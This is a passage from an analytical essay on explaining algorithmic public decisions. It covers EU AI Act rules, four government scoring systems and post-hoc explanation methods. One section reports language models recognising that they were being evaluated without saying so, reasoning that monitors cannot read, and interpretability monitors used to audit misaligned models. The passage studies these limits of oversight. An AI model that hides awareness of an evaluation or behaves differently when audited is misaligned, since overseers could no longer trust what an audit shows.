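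Zhong and colleagues compared this design with four alternatives, running each one four times with different starting friendships.

| How the home sets its policy | Average loneliness at the end |
|---|---|
| No events or visits | 0.717 |
| Fixed settings throughout | 0.674 |
| The model's diagnosis switches events between two intensities | 0.680 |
| The language model chooses all the settings | 0.687 |
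| The model's diagnosis feeds the fixed rules | 0.607 |

Residents were 11.7% less lonely under the rules than when the language model chose the settings itself. Zhong and colleagues conclude that transparency need not reduce performance. They attribute the difference to the rules' small, consistent changes to the settings, whereas the language model's settings went up and down.

The experiment doesn't establish that explanation. In all four runs, the rules raised the chance of a visit from 0.3 to its maximum and lowered the threshold from 0.6 to its minimum, while the intensity of events never changed. The rules therefore did little except provide more visits, which the final score did not penalize. A fixed policy with the most generous settings from the first day might have done as well or better, but Zhong and colleagues did not test one. The comparison is also weak evidence about current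 language models, which are far more capable than the one they used.

Zhong and colleagues describe the system as fully auditable by design, but they did not have it audited. The published rules allow some checks. The chance of a visit needs four increases to reach its maximum, and the threshold needs ten cuts to reach its minimum. The same trigger causes both changes, so the threshold should reach its limit at least six weekly rounds after the chance does. The paper reports day 134 for the chance and day 176 for the threshold, exactly six weeks apart. Nobody could do this check for the version in which the language model chose the settings.

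An auditor can also find a redundant term by reading the rules. Events should intensify by 0.05 or by a tenth of their urgency score, whichever is smaller, but only if that score exceeds 0.75. A tenth of such a score is always more than 0.05, so the increase is always 0.05.

The diagnoses are harder to check. According to the paper, the language model assesses only residents whose loneliness exceeds 0.6, typically 8 to 12 of them, yet an example from day 120 lists 30 residents as diagnosed. An auditor would have to ask which is right, because including less lonely residents could lower the average urgency and delay the extra visits. When Zhong and colleagues raised the average urgency needed to trigger those visits from 0.75 to 0.85 in two of the runs, final loneliness rose from 0.636 to 0.680, almost the same as with fixed settings in the main comparison. They report no test of whether the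 language model's urgency scores were correct, so an auditor could trace every extra visit to an average above 0.75 without knowing whether the residents needed it.

### What European law requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many uses of AI in credit, employment and public services. Suppliers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it properly. They must also provide instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known limitations. Suppliers owe these duties to a housing office that uses such a system, but not to its applicants.

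Article 13 does not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union adopted an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the technical standards were late, but that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. Systems already in use before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

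Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions the right to ask the organisation responsible for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies when the organisation bases the decision on the output of most high-risk systems in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

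The starting date of this right is unclear in practice. Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions, so it applies from 2 August 2026, the general date in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the Annex III uses as high-risk don't take effect until December 2027. A person who asks for an explanation before then may be told that no system legally counts as high-risk.

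Article 86 is also poorly suited to decisions about groups. A refused housing applicant is clearly the subject of a decision, and Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to judge people's eligibility for essential services. Choosing a clinic site doesn't involve judging anyone's eligibility, so residents of neighbourhood 3 probably couldn't use Article 86, even if their journeys became much longer.

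Lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much the right to explanation will achieve. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which published *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), campaigned for the right and wants explanations that let people challenge decisions effectively. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, the right is likely to have limited practical effect, partly because the EU's data protection law (GDPR) already contains a similar one.

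The GDPR lets people subject to certain automated decisions, such as automated credit checks, demand meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in Case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The Court held that the explanation must let the person understand which of their data the system used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, but it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

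None of these provisions requires a particular architecture. The Omnibus's list of technologies for accrediting the bodies that assess high-risk systems includes symbolic AI, machine learning, generative AI and agents. A housing office with an end-to-end network could give the kind of explanation the Court suggested by changing an applicant's data and running the network again. A hybrid makes it easier to say which values led to the decision, but an office that sent applicants only the trace could still fail the Court's test.

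Auditors also get the access they need mainly from the law. Under the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office can inspect companies' premises, appoint outside auditors, impose fines, and order companies to provide access to their systems and explain them. These powers apply to AI systems on the largest online platforms and search engines, and to most systems whose supplier also made the general-purpose model they are built on. National authorities would normally oversee a clinic model built by a local contractor.

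## Four public systems built from named parts

Governments had used systems with named parts for years before the AI Act, and some worked badly enough that courts, regulators and journalists investigated them. Four are well documented: the score that ranks patients for donor livers in the UK, the formula that replaced A-level exams in England in 2020, an algorithm that set hours of home care in Arkansas, and a model that Amsterdam built to screen welfare applications.

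All four systems consist of written rules or fairly simple statistical models, with no deep network. Their parts are much easier to read than those of a neural benefit model would be, so they are a favourable test of the argument for structure. Only the liver score and the exam formula decide for a group in the strict sense, because a liver or a high grade given to one person was no longer available to another. The other two assess people one at a time.

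### The liver score

Until March 2018, the UK offered donor livers to transplant centres by zone, and each centre chose a patient according to need. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge, then introduced a national scheme for livers from brain-dead donors. Most patients' places on the list now depend on a Transplant Benefit Score. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, who developed the scheme, describe its two statistical models in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. One predicts a patient's survival on the waiting list, and the other predicts survival after a transplant. The models use 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*.

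The score is the second prediction minus the first, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that both predictions stop at five years. Two invented patients show how this affects the ranking.

| Patient | Survival without a transplant | Survival with one | Gain over a lifetime | Gain within five years |
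|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3 years | 40 years | 37 years | 2 years |
| Aged 65 | 1 year | 12 years | 11 years | 4 years |

The older patient ranks first, although the younger one would gain more than three times as many years. The real models produce the same pattern. Among patients assessed in Edinburgh, those aged 60 or over had a median predicted survival of 263 days without a transplant and 1,599 days with one. For those aged 25 to 49, whose disease was about equally severe, the figures were 861 and 1,573 days. The predictions with a transplant differ by 26 days, so nearly all of the older patients' advantage comes from the waiting-list model.

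A patient group worked this out from the proposed design. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, it warned through official channels that a five-year cap would underestimate how much younger patients would benefit. The cap stayed because longer follow-up data were not readily available.

Narayanan and colleagues describe Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient whose case the *Financial Times* reported in November 2023. She learned by accident that the score existed, and when she asked the health service to explain it, she was repeatedly told that she wouldn't understand. There was no appeals process. She eventually found a web calculator, built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team, that showed her how strongly the score favoured older patients. She learned more from the calculator than from any official explanation, and she didn't need to understand the regression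 behind it.

Younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than the over-60s, according to BBC figures in TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm*. A liver specialist exaggerated in telling the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score over three financial years, and 285 more by other routes.

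The substitution test doesn't identify a faulty component here. Each model may predict five-year survival quite well, but that is the wrong target for a scheme meant to maximise the years gained. The trace does show where the age effect enters. Whether that effect is a fault depends on how much a death next month should count against decades of life later, and some people would defend a system that puts the most urgent patients first. Follow-up studies found the scheme saves more lives than the old one. Narayanan and colleagues suspect this is because it measures need better, or because the list became national, and that the model of survival after a transplant contributes little.

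A second problem was more clearly a mistake. The scheme used separate models, built from different data, for patients with and without liver cancer. Changing a patient's record from "no cancer" to "cancer", with everything else the same, raised the predicted survival without a transplant, which lowered the score. For most of the first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score.

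The models were ordinary regressions with readable coefficients, and each set of coefficients looked reasonable alone. The absurd result appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both models. NHS Blood and Transplant revised the models in October 2022 after its monitoring detected the effect on cancer patients. Attia, Rowe and Harrison then wrote about the problem in *The Lancet* and called for more transparency (*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, 2023).

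Named parts were most useful for smaller technical faults. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) records that staff got unexpected results when they re-estimated the models, and traced them to the choice of registration year in the baseline model. The agency's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* lists two more corrections. In September 2019, an untested change altered how many patients appeared on the matching list, and staff removed the change after eight days. In May 2023, they set the factor for whether a patient was in hospital to zero in the non-cancer models.

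The same review shows that an explicit rule can be easy to audit. The scheme is supposed to send a random 10% of certain livers to patients with less common conditions, whom it ranks separately. Of 4,910 such livers, 491 (10%) went to that group.

The age effect took much longer to address. In April 2025, seven patient organisations asked for a peer-reviewed, understandable account of the calculation and a review of the cap and the weight given to age. Their statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), also asked whether the 2022 correction for cancer patients had worked. They wanted the score to include quality of life, which would change its purpose. In December 2025, Manas announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025) that the official review was complete. He named two people to lead the changes, including Ian Rowe, a co-author of the *Lancet* letter.

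### A-level grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked schools for two things instead: a grade for each student and a ranking of the students in each subject. Its formula then worked in three steps, which Pearson's *The Direct Centre-level Performance approach* (2020) sets out in a diagram:

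1. Take the grades that the school's students got in the subject from 2017 to 2019.
2. Adjust that distribution up or down if this year's students had better or worse earlier exam results, as Ofqual's *Privacy impact statement* (2020) explains.
3. Hand out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

Suppose the first two steps give a chemistry class of 20 students two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. The student ranked first gets an A. She can't get an A*, the top grade, however good she is, because the class was allotted none. The student ranked third gets a B even if the teachers thought the top three students deserved the same grade.

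Anyone with the ranking and the distribution could reproduce these results by hand. The reason given to a student accurately explained her result, but she could do very little with it because it depended on how other people at her school had done in earlier years. Her own earlier results counted only through their effect on the whole class's distribution.

Ofqual had looked for students like her before results day. Its *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* describes analyses of extremely able students at schools with more average intakes. Ofqual had also decided not to adjust for schools whose results were improving or declining, because such trends were too unstable to predict from, and it told schools this in advance in a leaflet. The decision may have been statistically right, but it left schools that were really improving with no way to show it.

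Ofqual gave outsiders access to the method by publishing a technical manual and a data specification in the week of the results. Within about a week, FFT Education Datalab's *A level results 2020* (2020) used them to explain why results had risen most in subjects with small classes, such as music and modern languages. The formula gave more weight to teachers' grades in small classes, and those grades tended to be higher. The analysts at first thought that another step worked against larger schools, then corrected themselves, so even a published method took experts some effort to interpret.

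One criticism was that the formula favoured privileged students. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) compares the final grades with the teachers' grades and finds similar adjustments across socio-economic groups. The gap between the two sets of grades was larger for better-off students at A and A* and for worse-off students at lower grades. The comparison doesn't settle whether the final grades were fair, because it uses the teachers' grades as the baseline, and those may have been biased too.

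The problem came from combining the parts so that each student's grade depended on the school's record. No component was clearly broken. The history was accurate, and the sorting step did what Ofqual had specified. Nobody sat the exam, so there is no correct value to substitute for the second step's prediction, although one could say it should have predicted an A* for the chemistry class.

Ofqual didn't repair that step. According to *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, the calculated grades "did not command public confidence", and Ofqual told the exam boards to issue new ones. Within days of the results, each student received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one. The new rule was also explicit and even easier to follow, but it removed the limit on how many high grades a school could award.

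### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for elderly and disabled people on Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes, to get help at home with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In January 2016, the state moved to a two-part system, which the Arkansas Department of Human Services describes in *Court ordered information*. An assessment called ArPath records a person's condition, and a set of rules then assigns the person to a "resource utilization group" that determines their hours.

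Since 2013, the state had used ArPath only to decide who was eligible, so the new system reused an existing component for a second purpose. Advocates of structure count this kind of reuse as an advantage, but an assessment that separates eligible people from ineligible ones may be too coarse to determine whether someone needs 20 hours of help or 40.

Many people lost hours of care. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Arkansas Supreme Court, 2017), severely disabled people alleged that the change had cut their care by an average of 43%. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices—Fighting the 4,000 Cuts* reports that about 100 people came to a legal charity for help in one year, and that most of them had been getting 40 hours or more and had lost 20% to 60%. People whose hours rose would not have gone to a lawyer, so these figures don't show the effect on everyone. The state had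 released no data on which groups gained or lost.

The system was entirely a written rule, with no neural network to interpret. But the rule ran to 16 pages, and according to Legal Aid of Arkansas, the director of the responsible division and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand it. An official who doesn't understand the rule can't explain to a 90-year-old why her hours fell, or notice if the software misapplies it.

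The lawyers won mainly on procedure. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016) reports that, ten months after the change, a federal judge ruled that the state had not adequately notified the more than 7,000 people affected. In 2017, the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the new system. On 14 May 2018, a county judge, Wendell Griffen, found that the state had not given the public proper notice before adopting the algorithm, and barred its use until the state had done so. Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reports that he had to repeat the order a week later. By then the programme served about 8,800 people.

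None of these rulings decided whether the formula gave people the right number of hours, and none identified a faulty part. Arkansas also couldn't simply go back to having nurses set the hours, because a federal official wrote that the state couldn't let them use discretion in doing so, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

The state adopted an emergency rule and kept using the same formula. Griffen held it in contempt, but the Supreme Court overturned the finding 5–2 because the emergency rule satisfied his order (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Justices overturn contempt of court order*). Legislators also cleared the rules after hearing from people who had lost care. In the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*, the chairman who approved them calls the method "not the system we want". After more than two years of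 litigation, people had received proper notice of the formula, but many of them still thought it was wrong.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid this kind of outcome. From 2019 it developed Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home. More than half of the investigations found nothing wrong, and the city wanted to carry out fewer of them and choose them better.

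Smart Check used an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate, readable contribution from each input. It had 15 inputs, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, but not gender, nationality or age. An application scoring above 0.56 went to an enforcement officer, who checked whether it needed investigating. Other staff then carried out the investigation and made the final decision, according to the City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the entry in the public algorithm register.

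Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations and tested it on recent applications before using it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
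| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three rows show bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last shows bias against Dutch applicants. A readable model does not determine which row matters. The city chose the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly.

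To correct the gap, the city reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had needed investigating, it gave less weight to those of non-Western applicants and more to those of Western applicants. It did the opposite for cases that hadn't needed investigating. In tests, the gap almost disappeared.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model, and the bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at picking the right ones. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending about €500,000 plus €35,000 for consultants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

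The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applications. More than half of the training cases needed investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks raising the threshold would have easily fixed this. Nobody has traced the reversed bias to a component, although the model was built to be explainable and both the city and outsiders had its code. Investigators judged which flags were mistaken, and the city admitted that this judgement was open to interpretation, so part of the change in bias may come from how they labelled cases. Some of it could also be due to chance in a pilot of this size.

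Journalists had unusually good access for outsiders. They received the code and several versions of the model after a public records request. Privacy law barred them from seeing applicants' records, so they designed tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for eight demographic groups. The tests showed that the model wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants, which the city had not checked. The reweighting had widened this gap. However, the journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

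A council of 15 benefit recipients and advocates had objected before any of this. It persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, but in March 2022 it asked the city to stop altogether. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council was objecting to the system's purpose, so changing its parts would not have answered the objection.

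Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, who were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more accurate than the staff. An auditor who relied on that entry would be using results from before the pilot.

### Comparing the four

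| System | Who raised the main problem, and with what access | When | Traced to a part? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver score | A patient group, from the proposed design | Three years before launch | Yes, to the five-year cap that both models share | A review finished in December 2025, and changes were to follow |
| A-level formula | Ofqual, with the data; outside analysts, from the manual | Before results day, and within about a week after it | To the way the parts combined | Students got the teachers' grade if it was higher |
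| Arkansas care hours | People who lost hours, and their lawyers, through the courts | First ruling after ten months | No; the rulings were about notice | The state adopted the formula again by a formal rule |
| Smart Check | The city, with all the data; journalists, with the code and totals | In tests and the 2023 pilot | Only the excess of flags, probably to the threshold | The city dropped the model |

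Staff could trace an error to a particular part when people agreed on what that part should do. The liver scheme's staff could find a bad baseline year or an untested software change because everyone accepted what the software was supposed to do. The main disputes were about which outcome to predict, how to combine sound parts, or whether to have the system at all. In those disputes, people could at most use a trace to see where the choice had been made.

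Running the parts was also more useful than reading them. The cancer fault couldn't be seen in the coefficients, but it became obvious when someone changed one entry in a patient's record. Meredith learned more from a calculator than from any description. In Amsterdam, people couldn't tell from the list of 15 harmless-looking inputs which groups the model would wrongly flag. People can also run an end-to-end system if its owner lets them, so these cases support the argument for access at least as much as the argument for structure.

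None of the four systems was compared with an end-to-end system, so nobody can say whether a single network would have hidden these faults for longer or avoided some of them. The cases are also a biased sample, because they are known through people who complained and obtained evidence. Faults that nobody noticed don't appear in court records. Openness adds to the bias, since a city that publishes its code will look worse than one that doesn't. Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to get comparable material elsewhere, and Rotterdam told it that the city had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

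How quickly the systems were corrected had little to do with how well anyone had located the fault. In the liver scheme, patients identified the responsible setting before the scheme offered its first liver, and the official review finished ten years later. Ofqual replaced hundreds of thousands of A-level grades within days, without repairing any part of the formula. It acted quickly because students across the country received their results on the same morning and universities were about to allocate places.

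## Whether end-to-end systems can offer the same

Those four cases don't test premise 7 of the argument for structure, which is that end-to-end systems have no other way to supply what named parts supply. Researchers can try at least four other ways: fit an explanation to the network afterwards, read what a language model writes while it reasons, change the inputs and see how the decision changes, or translate the network's internal activity into text.

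### Explanations fitted afterwards

The two best-known tools are LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one case, and SHAP, which divides the output among the inputs. SHAP uses Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payment. It reveals the inputs one at a time, measures how much each changes the output, and averages those changes over every possible order.

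Suppose a network has learned the housing office's rule perfectly and gives priority to anyone who is disabled or homeless. An applicant is both. If SHAP reveals her disability first, the output goes from 0 to 1 and her homelessness adds nothing. In the other order, her homelessness adds 1 and her disability adds nothing. SHAP averages the two orders, so each condition scores ½. Suppose another network gives priority only to people who are both disabled and homeless. For the same applicant, whichever condition comes first adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each again scores ½.

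The two networks produce identical explanations for this applicant, but if she found somewhere to live, she would keep her priority under the first and lose it under the second. The scores correctly divide credit for the decision among the facts of her case, but they don't tell her the rule behind it, which is what she wanted to know.

Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, separates faithful explanations from plausible ones, which people find convincing. "Half for each condition" sounds like a description of how the office decides, so people can easily mistake it for one. SHAP scores, like other feature attributions, are also usually estimates in practice. An auditor could still use them to decide what to test first, such as the effect of an applicant's postcode if it gets a large score, but they contain nothing a second town could reuse.

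### What a language model writes while it reasons

Current language models often write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This text looks like a trace and sometimes works as one. If a model has to write down the nine clinic scores to add them, editing a score and letting the model continue should change its total. An auditor can make such edits to find out whether the answer depends on the text.

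Models seem to be relying less on written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can add nine numbers without writing out the sum may give an explanation that doesn't describe the calculation. Waterschoot and colleagues had already found explanations that didn't match the choices, though in much weaker models.

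Some omissions matter more to an auditor than to a resident. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. If a model detects an audit, its good behaviour during the audit is weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards. The additive rule in a hybrid can't detect an audit, although a language model that supplies its scores might.

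A model's written reasoning can still give residents something to dispute, such as a wrong travel time, and give auditors leads. Neither group should treat it as a record of how the model decided unless someone has tested it by editing the reasoning to see whether the decision changes.

### Changing the inputs

Testing a network by changing its inputs requires no theory about how it works inside. If the housing office removes "homeless" from the applicant's file and reruns it, the first network keeps her priority and the second withdraws it. This test therefore distinguishes two networks that SHAP could not tell apart. The result is also exactly true of the network the office uses, provided the network always gives the same answer to the same file. The office would have to repeat each test on a language model, because Du's models sometimes changed their choice when the prompt stayed the same.

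Testing changes to a file can miss conditions that matter. Under the first network, no single change to this applicant's file would remove her priority, so an officer who tried changes one at a time might conclude that neither condition mattered. A file with 40 yes-or-no facts allows 40 single changes and 780 pairs of changes, and there are about 1.1 trillion possible files. The office can't try them all, so it has to guess which combinations matter, whereas with the written rule it would only have to read one line.

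Altered files can also describe people or places that don't exist. If the council changes the recorded journey time to site B from 40 minutes to 20 but leaves the attendance records unchanged, the network's training data may contain nothing similar. This problem affects the benefit models inside a hybrid just as much.

For an individual applicant, input tests probably supply most of the information that a hybrid's trace would, and they work equally well for auditing outcomes. A second town that borrows the network can also use them to find where it goes wrong. But they cannot show what the network would have decided under the least-misery rule, because the network has no rule to replace.

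### Translating internal activity into text

A network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of a language model. The first describes a list of activations in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

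In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. For example, they revealed a user's gender or occupation when the model could have inferred it from the conversation. Researchers also used the method to find Opus 4.6's unspoken belief that it was being evaluated. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these descriptions did better than those without, and could succeed without seeing the data used to misalign the model.

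An auditor could use such a tool to check whether a housing model had inferred an applicant's ethnicity from the file. The tool would also help with hybrids, because their learned parts can encode the same unwanted information under a harmless-sounding label.

However, nothing in the training explicitly rewards descriptions for being true. A description can be incomplete or misleading and still let the second copy rebuild the numbers well enough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies by independent methods. Even if a description of what the model represents is true, the decision may not have depended on what it describes. To find out, an auditor would have to change the activations and see whether the decision changed.

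Anthropic has moved its research towards tools of this kind. For years its interpretability team mainly tried to break networks into understandable pieces and explain how these produce behaviour. In December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team now favours work that could help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translation into text looked tractable. Monitors built on such tools already run on Anthropic's deployed models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A council that used such a tool as its only explanation would rely on it more heavily than Anthropic does.

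The change follows several disappointments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, teams mapping the same network got different maps, and a feature labelled "God" could also respond to merely awe-inspiring text. The maps mostly failed to beat simpler methods at practical jobs such as detecting lies. A year earlier, Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had announced a similar retreat from ambitious reverse-engineering by Google DeepMind's team.

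Some researchers dispute that full explanations are out of reach. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of the neuron responses examined in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on the thresholds chosen. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi calls the work real progress but thinks some of the reaction went too far. In particular, the 90% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% that an earlier project found interpretable, because the two used different measures.

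If Cammarata is right, the council would have names for most of a network's neurons, which engineers and auditors could use to investigate a particular decision. But someone would have to check that each of these many thousands of names describes what its neuron represents, which is the same problem as with the label "benefit". Residents would still need a much shorter explanation of the decision.

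### Whether readable models have to be less accurate

A council might accept weaker explanations if an end-to-end system predicted much better. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people often assume this trade-off without checking for it. She also criticized the fitted explanations described above, arguing that an explanation that agreed with a black box in every case would amount to the same model, so a simpler one must be wrong in some cases.

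In her experience, when the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as age or number of previous arrests, simple and complex models are often about equally accurate after careful data preparation. She argues that this is to be expected because data about people are noisy and limited, so many different models usually come close to the best achievable accuracy. If that set of good models is large and varied, it probably includes one that people can understand.

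The conclusion is only probable, because a large set of good models could contain none that anyone can follow. The argument also assumes that the inputs already mean something, and that the builders have the skill and computing time to search for the readable model. The evidence is mixed, which is consistent with these conditions. In the food-rescue study, a list of weights applied to travel times and poverty rates gave the best predictions. On bird photographs with an incomplete list of concepts, the less leaky of Espinosa Zarlenga's two models was 25 points less accurate. A clinic model that uses journey times and counts of illness is closer to the food-rescue case, while one that uses doctors' notes is closer to the bird photographs.

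### Training prediction and allocation together

Critics of hybrids can also argue that training the predictor separately aims it at the wrong target. If the clinic's nine original scores are the true benefits, site A is best with 18 points. One model rates only site A too low, by a point for every neighbourhood. Its total for A is 15, so it picks site B, and the town loses 2 points of benefit. Another model rates all three sites a point too low for every neighbourhood. It picks A and loses nothing, although its average squared error is three times as large.

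The loss from acting on predictions instead of the truth is called regret:

Regret = W(d*(r); r) − W(d*(r̂); r),

where r is the true benefits, r̂ the predicted ones, d* the allocation that is best for a given set of benefits, and W the formula for the group's welfare. Decision-focused learning trains the predictor to reduce regret. To do this, the training algorithm has to work out how a small change in each prediction would change the allocation.

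Wang and Chen (2026), in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, train a predictor on three quantities at once:

regret + μ × (prediction error) + λ × (gap in prediction error between groups).

The weights μ and λ set how much accuracy and equal accuracy matter. Despite the paper's title, the method is a hybrid in the sense used here, because the predictor outputs a benefit for each person and an explicit optimiser then divides the budget.

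The researchers' main experiment used records of 48,784 patients, 11.4% of them Black. They constructed each patient's "true" benefit from chronic conditions and avoidable medical costs, then predicted it from 147 other facts. In the results below, the optimiser maximised −Σ 1/uᵢ, where uᵢ is the amount patient i receives multiplied by the benefit per unit. This formula strongly favours people who have little, since raising someone from 1 to 2 adds 0.5 to the score, while raising someone from 10 to 11 adds about 0.009. The table gives regret as a share of the best achievable score, so lower is better in every column.

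| Predictor | Trained to reduce | Regret | Squared error | Disparity between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Error only | 0.193 | 136.5 | 29.5 |
| Linear | Regret only | 0.229 | 346.5 | 101.3 |
| Linear | Regret and error | 0.130 | 191.7 | 41.7 |
| Linear | All three | 0.131 | 175.5 | 34.1 |
| Neural network | Error only | 0.139 | 118.9 | 21.2 |
| Neural network | Regret only | 0.129 | 270.3 | 71.0 |
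| Neural network | Regret and error | 0.129 | 129.5 | 27.3 |
| Neural network | All three | 0.130 | 126.8 | 25.3 |

Training the network on regret alone improved its decisions slightly but more than doubled its prediction error. The optimiser still receives a number called "benefit", which leads to good allocations but is a poor estimate of how much the patient would benefit. That makes the trade-off a bad one for anyone who wants to publish the trace. Adding prediction error to the training target removed most of the increase in error without measurably increasing regret.

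In the linear rows, the model trained on regret and error made allocations about as good as the network's, which fits Rudin's argument. But its squared error was 40% higher than that of the linear model trained only to predict. A hospital could therefore have a readable formula and good allocations, but it couldn't truthfully tell patients that the formula gave the best available estimate of their benefit.

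Joint training doesn't always help. Its advantage disappeared with welfare formulas that put less emphasis on the worst-off. In a second experiment, with three resources and artificial data, the jointly trained networks and the one trained only to predict differed in regret by no more than the variation between runs. Wang and Chen also cite theoretical work in which separate training does better when there is enough data and the predictor has the right form, but worse when the form is wrong.

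Every method in these experiments used the same explicit allocation step, so the experiments compare ways of training a hybrid and give a council no reason to abandon a named rule. However, training a predictor to reduce regret makes the rule harder to replace. Regret depends on the welfare formula W, so a predictor tuned to one formula may make serious mistakes under another, and the builders would need to train it again.

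### Hybrids against plain language models

For many public bodies, the realistic alternative to a hybrid system is a general-purpose language model with a good prompt. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (Han, Benamara and Zaraté, 2026) compares such prompting with the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a structured method from management science. The decision-maker lists criteria, rates how much more important one is than the other in each pair on a scale from 1 to 9, and turns these ratings into weights. The method then selects the option a with the largest weighted sum, Σⱼ wⱼ s(a, cⱼ), where wⱼ is the weight of criterion cⱼ and s(a, cⱼ) is the option's score on that criterion.

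The test had 60 legal questions, such as whether a judge's conduct was ethical or which body of law governs a contract. The baseline prompt gave the model a few worked examples. The structured versions put the whole process in one prompt, split it across three prompts, or divided the steps among several agents. The table shows how often each matched the benchmark's answers.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o mini |
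|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 68.3% | 68.3% | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| Whole process in one prompt | 66.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| Three prompts in turn | 43.3% | 43.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Agents designed by hand | 36.7% | 66.7% | 68.3% | 61.7% |
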